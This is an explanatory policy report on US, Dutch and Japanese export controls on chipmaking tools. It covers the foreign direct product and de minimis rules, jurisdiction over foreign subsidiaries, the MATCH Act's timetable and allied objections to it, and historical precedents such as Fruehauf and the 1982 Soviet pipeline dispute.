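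ASML can still threaten to grow elsewhere. In early 2024 it warned that it might expand outside the Netherlands, and the Dutch government responded with a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven. ASML's main complaints were about crowded infrastructure and proposed limits on skilled migrants, not export controls. But the response shows that the government takes such warnings seriously, and ASML could make the same threat to oppose stricter controls.

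Tokyo Electron's production would probably be easier to move, because the company makes etching and deposition tools like those that Applied and Lam already build in Southeast Asia. Its staff and suppliers are the bigger problem. After an earthquake badly damaged facilities in Japan, Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing equipment, chose to rebuild its site in Kumamoto. The head of its Japanese unit said that relocating the development work was impossible because its engineers had built up more than 20 years of experience there. Such experience matters more for research than for final assembly, which Tokyo Electron could move more easily if Japan's rules became much stricter than its neighbours'.

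### Designing out American parts

Dutch and Japanese firms have more to gain from removing American technology from their machines than from moving production, because the United States claims authority over the machines through that technology. CSET warned in 2022 that such rules can stop companies from shipping from foreign factories in the short run, but give them a reason to remove American technology in the long run.

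Some American parts would be harder to replace than others. ASML might be able to switch from Cymer's light sources to Gigaphoton's in its DUV scanners, but it has no such alternative for EUV. Electronics may be the most tedious problem. According to Rhodium Group, a single American chip in a tool can be enough to bring it under the December 2024 rules. A company trying to avoid those rules would have to check every circuit board, including those inside parts it buys from others.

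A toolmaker would also have to regain buyers' trust after redesigning a machine. KLA says chipmakers spend heavily on testing and integrating a new inspection tool, then usually keep it on that production line for a long time. A fab might therefore refuse a version with unfamiliar parts unless it had no alternative. Chinese fabs often have none, so a toolmaker might design a separate model for them.

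The satellite industry offers a precedent. In 1999 the United States began to control exports of commercial satellites and their parts as if they were weapons. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by developing satellites without the controlled American parts, and by the mid-2000s Chinese rockets were launching them. The redesign took about six years and won the company business, but some controlled parts remained. In 2013 Thales Alenia said that American suppliers had wrongly described those parts as unrestricted.

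In chipmaking, the Chinese toolmakers that have been replacing American suppliers have the strongest reason to do the same. ASML services some Chinese machines without American parts, but this is a much smaller step because it doesn't require redesigning the scanner.

Governments would find design-out harder to notice than a new factory, because a machine may look and perform the same without American parts. The first sign would probably be American parts makers losing orders from a toolmaker whose sales were still growing. Officials could also look for models sold only in China, or ask toolmakers for lists of parts. By the time the signs were clear, the toolmaker might already have signed contracts with new suppliers and have little reason to go back.

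## How can a country's controls reach a factory abroad?

An ordinary export control applies when goods leave a country's territory. It doesn't cover the same machine built abroad.

Japan ran into this problem in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston. The move was legal and greatly weakened the control.

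To reach a factory abroad, a government needs a basis for jurisdiction other than its border. American rules use the origin of the goods, the share of American parts in them, the technology used to make them, and the nationality of the people and companies involved.

### Counting American parts

Goods made in the United States stay under American export rules wherever they go, so the rules still covered the implanters that Applied Materials finished in South Korea. But a machine built entirely in Penang is not American-made, even if an American company designed it and owns the factory.

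The de minimis rule covers these foreign-built machines when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value. That share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026). Parts count as controlled if they would need a licence to be shipped to the same destination by themselves.

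Suppose an etcher built in Malaysia sells for $5 million and contains $1 million worth of controlled American parts. The parts make up 20% of the price, so the rule doesn't cover the machine. With $1.3 million worth of parts, the share rises to 26% and American rules apply to the whole machine. The manufacturer has to value the parts at their fair market price in the country where it builds the machine, according to the regulation on CustomsMobile. An American parent therefore can't get under the threshold by selling parts cheaply to its own subsidiary.

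The technology used to design or build the machine doesn't count towards the share. An etcher designed in California and assembled in Penang from Asian parts has 0% American content under this rule.

BIS has removed the threshold for a few tools, so any controlled American content is enough to bring them under US rules. It did this for some immersion scanners in October 2023, a move Rhodium Group describes as a way to make the Netherlands expand its own controls.

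### Following the technology

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can cover machines that contain few or no American parts. It applies to a foreign-made item that is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, meaning that a company used that technology or software to make it. It also applies to an item made in a factory whose main equipment is a direct product of such technology or software, even if a foreign company built that equipment.

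The FDPR is a set of rules, of which Hamamoto counts 11 as of October 2026. Most depend on how a company made the item, where or to whom it is going, and whether the seller knows this or has reason to know. The rules have no percentage threshold below which an item is exempt.

BIS first used the FDPR on a large scale in 2020, against Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan with American equipment, so it needed an American licence to continue. It stopped supplying Huawei that September. The American disk-drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei after its competitors stopped, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. Hard drives need no licence for most buyers, but the Huawei rule applies regardless of the product.

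### The two equipment rules of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS extended the FDPR to chipmaking tools, partly to stop sales to restricted Chinese fabs through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two rules:

- The countrywide rule covers a short list of advanced tools going to any buyer in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo.
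- The fab rule covers a much longer list of tools and parts going to particular companies, which BIS marks with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

The fab rule first applied to 16 listed companies, including SMIC subsidiaries and fabs connected to Huawei. The list still had 16 companies in October 2026, though Hamamoto says the rule now also covers other Chinese fabs that make advanced logic chips or DRAM, the main type of computer memory. In September 2025 BIS extended the rule to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it later suspended the extension. The US and Chinese governments have said the suspension will last until 10 January 2027.

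A foreign-made tool on either list falls under American authority if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. It also falls under American authority if it contains something made in that kind of factory, such as a computer chip.

The last condition is by far the broadest. Suppose an American company sells an etcher to a fab in Taiwan. The fab uses it to make a small control chip, which a Japanese toolmaker buys and puts on a circuit board inside a deposition tool. The tool now contains a chip made with American-designed equipment, so the rules can cover it even if neither the chip nor the tool was ever in the United States. Testing or packaging a chip with American equipment has the same effect as etching it.

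Toolmakers can't easily trace the history of every chip they buy, and qualifying American tools are very common in the world's fabs, so BIS presumes that any chip has passed through at least one of them. If a listed machine contains a chip, the seller must resolve this "red flag" before shipping the machine. *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, from the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls this the "Just One IC Rule" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip).

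At the same time, BIS removed the de minimis threshold for listed tools that contain a US-origin chip and are going to buyers that the two rules cover.

McGuire considers the rules nearly impossible to design around, because a toolmaker would need chips made without any American technology. Only China is trying to build a supply chain for such chips. For chipmaking tools at least, this weakens CSET's 2022 warning that extraterritorial rules would encourage companies to design out American technology. Avoiding the rules could become easier if Chinese fabs learn to make simple control chips entirely on Chinese tools, but a modern chipmaking tool also needs more powerful processors.

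Some early evidence suggests that the rules worked. McGuire notes that American toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after December 2024. But three months is a short time, and the fabs may have bought extra tools just before the rules took effect.

### Who is exempt?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 exempt countries: 29 European countries, including the Netherlands and Germany, plus Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, although all five have factories that make chipmaking tools.

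The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the exempt governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal power to control the most important tools. They don't have to show that they use this power. Any other country can free its exporters from the countrywide rule by adopting "equivalent" controls. Under BIS's definition, the country must both put the tool on its own control list and review licence applications in the same way as the United States.

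Whether a seller needs a licence also depends on where its ultimate parent company is based. This matters most for the fab rule, which is stricter for an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia than for a Dutch company's. The Dutch subsidiary needs a licence only for certain node-agnostic tools, including some DUV scanners.

| Tool ships from | Seller's ultimate parent is in | Advanced tools to any buyer in China | Other listed tools to Footnote 5 fabs |
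|---|---|---|---|
| An exempt country | Anywhere except China and other embargoed countries | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | Anywhere except China and other embargoed countries | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence for certain node-agnostic tools, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Singapore or Malaysia | An exempt country | Licence, unless the host has equivalent controls | Licence for certain node-agnostic tools |
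| Singapore or Malaysia | The United States | Licence, unless the host has equivalent controls | Licence for all of them |

The exemption in the first row applies to any seller in an exempt country whose parent isn't Chinese or from another embargoed country, so an American company's subsidiary can use it. Lam has a plant in Austria, and KLA has plants in Germany and Britain. As BIS describes the two rules, those plants could ship without an American licence unless another American rule applied, such as the 25% threshold. Austrian, German or British controls would then be the main obstacle.

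BIS may also be more lenient where a competitor could fill the order. If a foreign tool that does the same job needs no American licence, BIS reviews applications to sell to a Footnote 5 fab case by case, unless the fab's entry on the list sets a stricter policy. This protects toolmakers from losing orders to exempt competitors, but it means that exempting one country can also loosen the rule for toolmakers elsewhere.

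Other versions of the FDPR have no such exemptions for allied countries. For example, a Japanese company may need an American licence to sell to a Huawei-related company marked with "Footnote 1", even if it ships from Japan.

### Binding people and companies

The restrictions on US persons apply to people and companies rather than machines. They cover an American company's foreign branches, which are part of the company, but not subsidiaries set up under another country's law, which are separate companies. Lam's Malaysian subsidiary is therefore not a US person, although Lam itself is.

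An American parent can't arrange a forbidden sale through its subsidiary, and American employees can't work on it. But the subsidiary's foreign staff could make the sale if no other rule covered the machine. Rhodium says BIS cannot impose a "foreign persons" rule to match the one for US persons, so it uses the FDPR and the de minimis rule to get a similar result.

The 2018 law behind these controls gives the government power over items under US jurisdiction and over the activities of US persons. The December 2024 rules stay within those powers. A machine comes under the rules because of American technology, and the parent company's location then determines only who needs a licence for it.

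### Three machines, each with a way out

The following table applies each rule to three advanced tools bound for Chinese chipmakers that have no connection to Huawei. An American firm builds an etcher in Malaysia, with controlled American parts worth 20% of its value. A Dutch firm moves production of a deposition tool to Singapore, and American parts make up 10% of the tool's value. A Japanese firm removes every American part from an etcher it still builds in Japan, but the etcher contains ordinary chips from Taiwan.

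| Legal basis | American etcher from Malaysia | Dutch tool from Singapore | Redesigned Japanese etcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country's border | Does not apply to the finished machine | Does not apply to the finished machine | Japan can require a licence |
| American-made goods | Applies only to the parts | Applies only to the parts | Does not apply |
| 25% de minimis rule | Does not apply, at 20% | Does not apply, at 10% | Does not apply, at 0% |
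| FDPR, through one chip | US licence needed | US licence needed | Covered, but exempt because it ships from Japan |
| US persons | Binds the parent and American staff | Little effect, since BIS exempts Americans who work for Dutch firms | Little effect, since BIS exempts Americans who work for Japanese firms |
| A headquarters rule, if adopted | United States can require a licence | Netherlands can require a licence | Japan can require a licence |
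| Host country's own control, if adopted | Malaysia can require a licence | Singapore can require a licence | Japan is already the host |

Before December 2024, the American etcher could have reached China without a licence as long as no Americans helped to sell it, but the new rules do not allow this.

Moving to Singapore to escape Dutch controls would leave the Dutch firm worse off. Its tool would need an American licence if exported from there, but only a Dutch one if exported from the Netherlands.

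Removing American parts from its tools does not help the Japanese firm under the December 2024 rules. With or without those parts, a tool shipped from Japan is exempt, and one shipped from Malaysia is covered because its chips are made with American technology. The parts would matter again only if BIS limited the rules to tools that contain them, or if the firm could find chips made without American technology.

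The controls' reach abroad depends on the United States being able to punish a foreign company that disobeys. American officials can't search a warehouse in Penang without Malaysia's permission, but they can fine a company's American business or cut the company off from American parts, software and customers. These penalties are a serious threat to ASML or Tokyo Electron, but a small toolmaker that sells only to China and buys nothing from America has much less to lose.

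### A rule based on headquarters

Each supplier country could instead apply its controls to its own firms wherever they build their tools. The United States would require Lam and every company it controls to get an American licence for a listed tool. The Netherlands would do the same for ASML, and Japan for Tokyo Electron.

This would cover all three machines in the table without counting parts or tracing chips. Firms would have less reason to move production or redesign the tool, since neither would change whether the controls applied. No government would have to claim authority over another country's firms, which is the most contentious part of the FDPR. Officials could also inspect the headquarters and question the executives of the companies they regulate.

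The United States already has rules of this kind for other purposes. Its embargo on Cuba covers foreign companies that Americans own or control, and its sanctions on Iran have done so since 2012. Allen and Goldston note that Taiwan limits the support its citizens and firms can give China's chip industry.

But a subsidiary also has to obey the law of the country it operates in. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves because of the American embargo. Canadian law forbade companies in Canada to comply with it, so the subsidiary risked a penalty in Canada if it obeyed the embargo, and its parent risked one in the United States if it didn't. The subsidiary soon put the pyjamas back on sale. Malaysia or Singapore could pass a similar law if it wanted to protect its factories' exports.

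A company can also escape the controls by changing its parent. If Lam sold its Malaysian plant to an investor in Dubai, the plant would no longer belong to an American group. Takeover reviews and shareholder approval make it hard to move a whole company this way, but selling one factory is easier. Governments would also have to decide what counts as control of a company. A 50% threshold is simple to apply, but two firms could stay below it by each taking 49% of a joint venture and leaving the rest to a friendly local partner.

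Controls on technology could make this kind of escape much harder. A factory in Malaysia needs drawings, software and spare parts from its parent, and the parent's government can require a licence before any of these leave the country. It can grant the licence on condition that the finished machines don't go to China without its approval. The condition can bind a new owner too, if the government makes it a term of the sale. These controls are less useful for technology the factory already has or its engineers developed locally.

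A headquarters rule also wouldn't bind toolmakers from countries that don't adopt it. If only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopted the rule, South Korea's toolmakers would still be free to sell.

### What international law permits

International law limits how far a country can extend its laws beyond its borders. Governments most often rely on three grounds:

- **Territory.** A country can regulate what happens on its soil. Some countries, including the United States, also claim authority over acts abroad that have substantial effects at home.
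- **Nationality.** A country can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are.
- **Protection of the state.** A country can punish foreigners for certain acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions. The usual examples are spying, counterfeiting its money and forging its passports.

Nationality easily justifies the restrictions on US persons. The FDPR is harder to justify when a foreign company sells a foreign-built machine to China. European governments have long argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so an American chip inside a Dutch machine doesn't make the machine American.

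Washington's best argument is that the controls protect the state. BIS says that advanced chips could help China develop nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and AI for its armed forces, which are plainly matters of national security. But the harm is much less direct than with counterfeiting, because it occurs only if an etcher makes chips, the chips reach the Chinese armed forces, and those forces use them against the United States or its allies. If harm this indirect is enough, a government could claim authority over much of foreign trade.

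China has made a similar claim. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, or products made with certain Chinese technology. It suspended the rule a month later under a truce with the United States. A scanner contains many magnets and other parts that may use rare earths, so both governments could claim authority over the same ASML machine.

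### Is a foreign subsidiary foreign?

A headquarters rule has a firmer basis, because a country can regulate its own companies. The dispute is over whether a subsidiary abroad counts as one of them.

A company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not on who owns it. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company supplied electricity in Spain but was incorporated in Canada, and most of its shareholders were said to be Belgian. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The International Court ruled that Belgium had no right to bring the claim because the company was Canadian.

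By that test, Lam's Malaysian subsidiary is Malaysian, and Washington can't regulate it merely because Americans own it. However, the court was deciding which country could bring a claim for harm to a company, not which country could give the company orders. Supporters of a headquarters rule can also argue that the rule binds the American parent, which has to use its control of the subsidiary to prevent the sale.

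The French *Fruehauf* case shows how a host country can defeat that approach. Fruehauf-France made truck trailers and was two-thirds owned by an American company. In late 1964 it agreed to supply trailers to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to sell them to China. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the deal because of the embargo on China.

Berliet refused to cancel its order and threatened to claim damages that could have ruined Fruehauf-France. Fruehauf-France's French directors, who were in the minority, went to court. In 1965 the court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and complete the order. An appeal court in Paris upheld the appointment, noting that the company's collapse would put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then dropped the matter because the American parent no longer controlled its subsidiary.

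The French judges relied on company law and the interests of Fruehauf-France, so the case doesn't settle what international law allows. The ruling also depended on a signed contract and a large claim for damages. A headquarters rule that exempted existing contracts would avoid that problem but let some machines through. Still, the case shows that a parent company controls its subsidiary only as long as local courts uphold that control. In 1982, during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, a Dutch court also refused to apply American rules to an American firm's Dutch subsidiary.

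American legal scholars accept some of these objections. The American Law Institute's 1987 summary of foreign relations law says a country may not ordinarily regulate foreign companies just because its nationals own them. It allows exceptions when a major national interest is at stake and the policy can't work otherwise, but a conflict with the host country's law counts against making one. A country could make a good case for an exception for chipmaking tools if the host country didn't object.

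A host government is less likely to object to a rule that several countries share. Malaysia might resent an order from Washington that protects American interests at the expense of Malaysian jobs. But it would gain less by blocking the order if Dutch and Japanese firms in Malaysia were under the same restriction, because customers couldn't switch to those firms, and the firms couldn't avoid the restriction by moving to another country.

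### What Dutch, EU and Japanese law allow

Not all the supplier countries could adopt a headquarters rule immediately. Allen and Goldston found that no American ally has a meaningful equivalent to the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), and the Dutch and Japanese controls on tools mainly cover exports from their own territory.

The EU's dual-use regulation, which Dutch controls rely on, covers goods that leave the EU. If a Dutch firm's subsidiary builds a machine in Singapore and ships it to China, nothing leaves the EU at that point. Dutch limits on services provided abroad don't apply either, because they don't cover advanced chipmaking.

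Dutch officials can control the earlier steps, because their licence requirement also covers software and technology for the listed machines. A Dutch firm that wanted to build a listed scanner in Singapore would need permission to send the designs there. The government could refuse, or try to set conditions on where the finished scanners may go. This is probably the closest existing Dutch law comes to a headquarters rule.

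EU sanctions go further, binding EU citizens and companies anywhere in the world. Since 2024, the EU's sanctions on Russia have also required EU parent companies to make their "best efforts" to ensure that subsidiaries they control outside the EU don't undermine the sanctions. This avoids giving orders directly to the foreign subsidiary, and allows for the possibility that local law limits what the parent can do. The EU could copy this model for chipmaking tools, but sanctions need the agreement of every member state.

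Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers exports from Japan and transfers of listed technology to other countries. It also covers what a Japanese company's employees and agents do abroad on its behalf. But a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is a separate company, so the act generally doesn't cover its exports. Like the Netherlands, Japan could control the technology before it leaves the country, but would probably need a new law to regulate everything its firms build abroad.

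The United States might need new legislation too, because its 2018 export control law doesn't treat foreign subsidiaries as US persons. Congress can extend a prohibition to them, as it did in the US sanctions on Iran.

### Asking host countries to join

The alternative is to persuade countries such as Singapore and Malaysia to control the tools themselves. This has the soundest legal basis because each government would be regulating exports from its own territory. Its customs officers could inspect shipments, and its courts would support the rule. The control would cover both local firms and subsidiaries, and it would still apply if the factory were sold.

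The drawback is that toolmakers have many possible host countries to choose from. If Malaysia joined, a toolmaker could build its next plant in Thailand or India, and the supplier countries would have to negotiate with that host too. A headquarters rule would apply to the new plant from the first day. Hosts also have less reason to agree than supplier countries do, because they compete for factories and may not share Washington's fears about China.

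Countries that host these factories might still cooperate for access to American technology. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit to export advanced AI chips of American origin, after complaints that smugglers were sending them through the country to China. Requiring a permit for chipmaking tools would be a bigger step, because Malaysia makes the tools but only trades in the chips.

The two approaches would work well together. Supplier countries could apply their controls to their own firms everywhere, then concentrate on reaching agreements with the few host countries where those firms already have large plants or where local companies can make comparable tools. Such agreements would also reduce the risk of another case like *Fruehauf*.

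The December 2024 rules give countries that host the factories less incentive than they could to adopt their own controls. If Malaysia adopted equivalent controls, its exporters would no longer need American licences under the countrywide rule but would still need them under the fab rule. South Korea can free its exporters from both by doing the same. BIS could offer Malaysia and Singapore the same terms by changing its own regulations, without waiting for Congress.

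## What would the MATCH Act require of allies, and why do they object?

The MATCH Act would give supplier countries a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If a country missed it, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports. The Dutch government accepts that China should not have the most advanced tools and already restricts them. It objects to Washington deciding Dutch export policy and to losing sales of older machines.

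### Not yet law

Congressional negotiators put the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December 2026. The text draws on the Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July, according to the committee (2026). As of 9 December it had not become law. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), but the Senate would also have to pass it and the president sign it.

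Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so a measure inside one has much better odds of becoming law than a standalone bill. That is why the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the main priority was to get the act out of the defence bill, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Removal still seemed possible on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) appeared, but hours later the negotiators released a text that included the act.

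McGuire told Reuters that the negotiators had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The amendment that Baumgartner offered in June details how the act is meant to work, though the negotiators may have changed its dates and lists.

The versions of the bill differ most visibly in the deadline they set for allies. The bill as introduced in April gave them 150 days from enactment, while the House texts of April and June gave them 240. Xinhua was still reporting 150 days in late November.

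### The timetable

The table applies the June text to a law signed on 31 December 2026.

| Days after enactment | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | US officials open talks with supplier countries | 31 December 2026 |
| 90 | Agencies finish their first review of tools and facilities | 31 March 2027 |
| 120 | Agencies report to Congress on the talks | 30 April 2027 |
| 240 | Agencies certify that all allies have aligned, or name those that haven't | 28 August 2027 |
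| 300 | Last possible deadline, if the Commerce Secretary grants a waiver | 27 October 2027 |
| Five years | The act expires | 31 December 2031 |

The review produces a list of "key chokepoint" equipment, the act's term for linchpin tools, and a list of key facilities in China and other countries of concern. Every fab there that makes advanced-node chips counts as a key facility, unless an exception for existing foreign-owned plants covers it. So does any plant belonging to SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, if American end-user or end-use controls already restricted the company at the start of 2026. An SMIC plant could therefore be listed even if it makes only chips for washing machines.

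American diplomats would ask each ally for countrywide controls on the listed tools, with a presumption of denial. They would also ask for a presumption of denial on sales of any tool or part to a key facility, and a licence requirement for servicing there. Current Dutch and Japanese rules are much narrower, requiring licences only for certain advanced tools, whoever the buyer is.

An ally could also satisfy the act with different rules that have "the same practical effect". This matters for the Netherlands and Japan, whose laws don't let them single out China or, in most cases, name a Chinese chipmaker. They could keep rules that apply to every destination and refuse applications to export to China.

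The term "allied supplier country" is misleading because it covers any country outside the countries of concern that makes a listed tool or component. Malaysia and Singapore could qualify because of their American-owned factories. The agencies can give the certification only if every such country has aligned.

### Is 240 days enough?

Allies would have less time than the deadline suggests, because they would not see the full list until the review ended. The June text would give them 150 days from then. The bill as introduced set a 60-day review, which would have left them 90 days.

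In 2023 Japan took 114 days from announcing its controls to putting them into effect, and the Netherlands took 177. At that pace, both would have missed the act's original deadline. Under the June text, Japan would meet the deadline and the Netherlands would need the waiver. Both could start earlier on the tools in the act's minimum list, which they would know from the first day. But both governments had settled much of the substance before they announced the 2023 controls, so they would probably need more time under the act than those figures suggest.

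The Commerce Secretary could grant the waiver once, for up to 60 days. The Secretary would have to certify that the delay served national security and that the allies in question were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The Secretary would also have to tell Congress what the government had done to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime.

### What happens to an ally that refuses

If the agencies can't certify that every country has aligned, the Secretary must extend American countrywide controls to listed tools exported from those that haven't. A separate rule would prohibit those countries' firms from sending anything the act covers to a key facility.

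The June text suggests several ways to do this. Commerce could withdraw the exemption that Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries have from the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking tools. It could restrict what a foreign toolmaker may do with American components. It could also apply an existing rule that forbids anyone from servicing or dealing in goods they know to be involved in a violation of American export law.

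The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then write to the chief executives of toolmakers in allied countries to explain their obligations and the penalties for violating them. The penalties under the 2018 export control law include fines of twice the value of a sale and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison.

The licence requirement for servicing at key facilities could hurt allies that cooperate, because it applies to all servicing there, not only to work by firms from countries that refuse to cooperate. As written, if only Malaysia refused, a Dutch engineer could need an American licence even though the Netherlands had done everything Washington asked.

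Once an ally aligned, the agencies "may" lift the American controls on its exports, but they would not have to, so the ally would have no guarantee of regaining authority over those exports. If it later weakened its rules or began approving more licences, the agencies would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of establishing that it had done so.

After five years, the Act's deadlines, reviews and minimum list would expire, but BIS could probably keep most of the controls under its existing powers.

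### One American part, one phone call, one exempt factory

The act covers any foreign-made item with "more than zero percent" controlled American content. The current threshold for most tools bound for China is 25%. Under the June text, a single controlled American valve worth $5,000 would bring a $5 million Dutch deposition tool under the act. The valve makes up 0.1% of the tool's value, the same share as the threshold in China's October 2025 rule on rare earths, which American officials condemned. Removing the valve wouldn't exempt the tool, because the act also covers machines that contain chips presumably made with American technology.

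The act defines servicing just as broadly, to include repairs, software updates, training, troubleshooting, process adjustments and sharing good maintenance practice, whether in person or remotely. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who talks a technician at SMIC through a fault over the phone would be servicing the machine. Current US rules on servicing mainly bind US persons. The act would attach the restriction to the machine, so the engineer's nationality would no longer matter. It is uncertain whether the restriction would stop the machines from working or only wear them down.

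The MATCH Act would exempt factories in China that belong to companies based elsewhere, provided the factories exist when the act becomes law. The main beneficiaries would be Samsung's flash memory plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's memory plant in Wuxi and TSMC's fab in Nanjing. Cutting them off would hurt South Korea and Taiwan and raise memory prices everywhere. A plant would lose the exemption if a Chinese company took it over. It isn't clear whether a new production hall beside an old one would count as an existing factory.

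### The case for a deadline

Supporters point out that Washington has been negotiating over immersion scanners and other tools since at least 2022, yet allied firms can still sell advanced Chinese fabs tools that American firms can't. An ally that refuses to match American controls currently keeps those sales. If it still refused after the act's deadline, it would lose them, along with its say over the licences, so it might as well write the rules itself. In the etcher example, each country did best by selling while the other banned sales, and the act would remove that option.

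This holds only if allies believe that Washington would enforce the controls. The act is meant to convince them by taking the decision away from an administration that might prefer a trade deal. It also has support from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version.

The second motive is fairness to American firms. It is hard to ask Lam Research to give up a customer that Tokyo Electron may keep, although much of what ASML and Tokyo Electron gained in China came from scanners that no American company makes. Under the June text, the Secretary may not use the waiver in a way that harms American firms' technological lead over allied ones, and nothing in the act requires the agencies to adopt controls that allies don't match in practice.

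The conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation urged House leaders on security grounds to keep stronger chip controls in the final defence bill. They wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting gaps in the current rules. The scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, gave momentum to the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The technology industry opposed all three bills, according to a July article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

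The argument about stockpiling is weaker. The June text allows eight months, or ten with the waiver, which is hardly faster than the 9–11 months that allies took after October 2022. If China kept buying about 50 immersion scanners a year, it would get 33 more in 240 days and 41 in 300, and more still if it rushed its purchases. The original 150 days would have limited it to about 21. The act would, however, add an end date for sales, whereas the 2023 rules left ASML's NXT:1980i largely on sale.

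### Dutch objections

The Dutch government has fought the bill harder as it has come closer to passing. In November it called the act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 3 December the lower house of parliament took the unusual step of deciding to write directly to Congress (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin*, 2026). A day later Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would write as well (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). By 9 December Sjoerdsma was on the way to Washington, and EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden* (2026) reported that Jetten and other ministers were also lobbying in America.

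The allies mainly object to losing control over their own export decisions. Export licensing is part of national security policy, and Sjoerdsma says the Dutch can't leave that to another country. Under the act, even if Dutch officials found no risk in an application and approved it, ASML couldn't ship the machine without US permission.

Jetten also called the act "unnecessary, given the existing rules and agreements", quoted in ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The existing rules have kept ASML's best machines out of China but haven't stopped SMIC from making AI chips on older ones. Dutch ministers can reasonably say that they weigh the security risk differently from Congress, but it is harder to argue that the present rules already achieve what Congress wants.

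### Brussels, ASML and Tokyo

The Dutch minister, Sjoerdsma, has tried to make this a European dispute. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma argues the bill would put European industry at a disadvantage and planned to raise it with the other EU trade ministers on 30 November. Other European governments back the Dutch, partly because the same method could one day be used to restrict their own exports.

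The European Commission's position follows from older disputes, in which the EU has held for decades that American laws binding European companies outside the United States breach international law. Ten members of the Dutch parliament evidently thought the Commission was not speaking up enough. In late November they proposed a motion calling on the Dutch government to press the Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial parts.

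ASML came out against the act on 9 December, warning of knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar put €5–7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, ABC News reports, or 15–21% of the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's losses at up to $9 billion, or roughly €8 billion.

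These figures are sales at risk, and the actual loss would probably be much smaller. Morningstar thinks ASML could redirect most of the machines to other buyers. If it found buyers for two-thirds of them, it would lose €1.7–2.3 billion a year, or 5–7% of its 2025 revenue. Service income would be harder to replace, because it comes from maintaining machines already installed in China. If the AI boom gave way to a slump, losing its Chinese customers would hurt ASML much more.

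Japan has been less outspoken than the Netherlands, but its conduct since 2023 suggests it has similar objections. When Japan adopted its controls, it chose not to presume that applications would be denied, but the act would require it to refuse most Chinese applications. The act would also affect more firms in Japan than in the Netherlands, because Japan makes etchers, deposition tools, coater/developers and many of the parts inside them.

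Japanese officials also have to consider companies that don't make chipmaking tools. In 2024, Toyota reportedly warned them that China might respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals that carmakers need.

### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

European governments have defied an American export control before and won. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks lent much of the money and European firms supplied the equipment, including turbines to drive the gas through the pipe. The turbines used rotors designed by the American company General Electric.

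After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American firms from supplying the project. European firms kept supplying it. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Many of these firms had already signed contracts.

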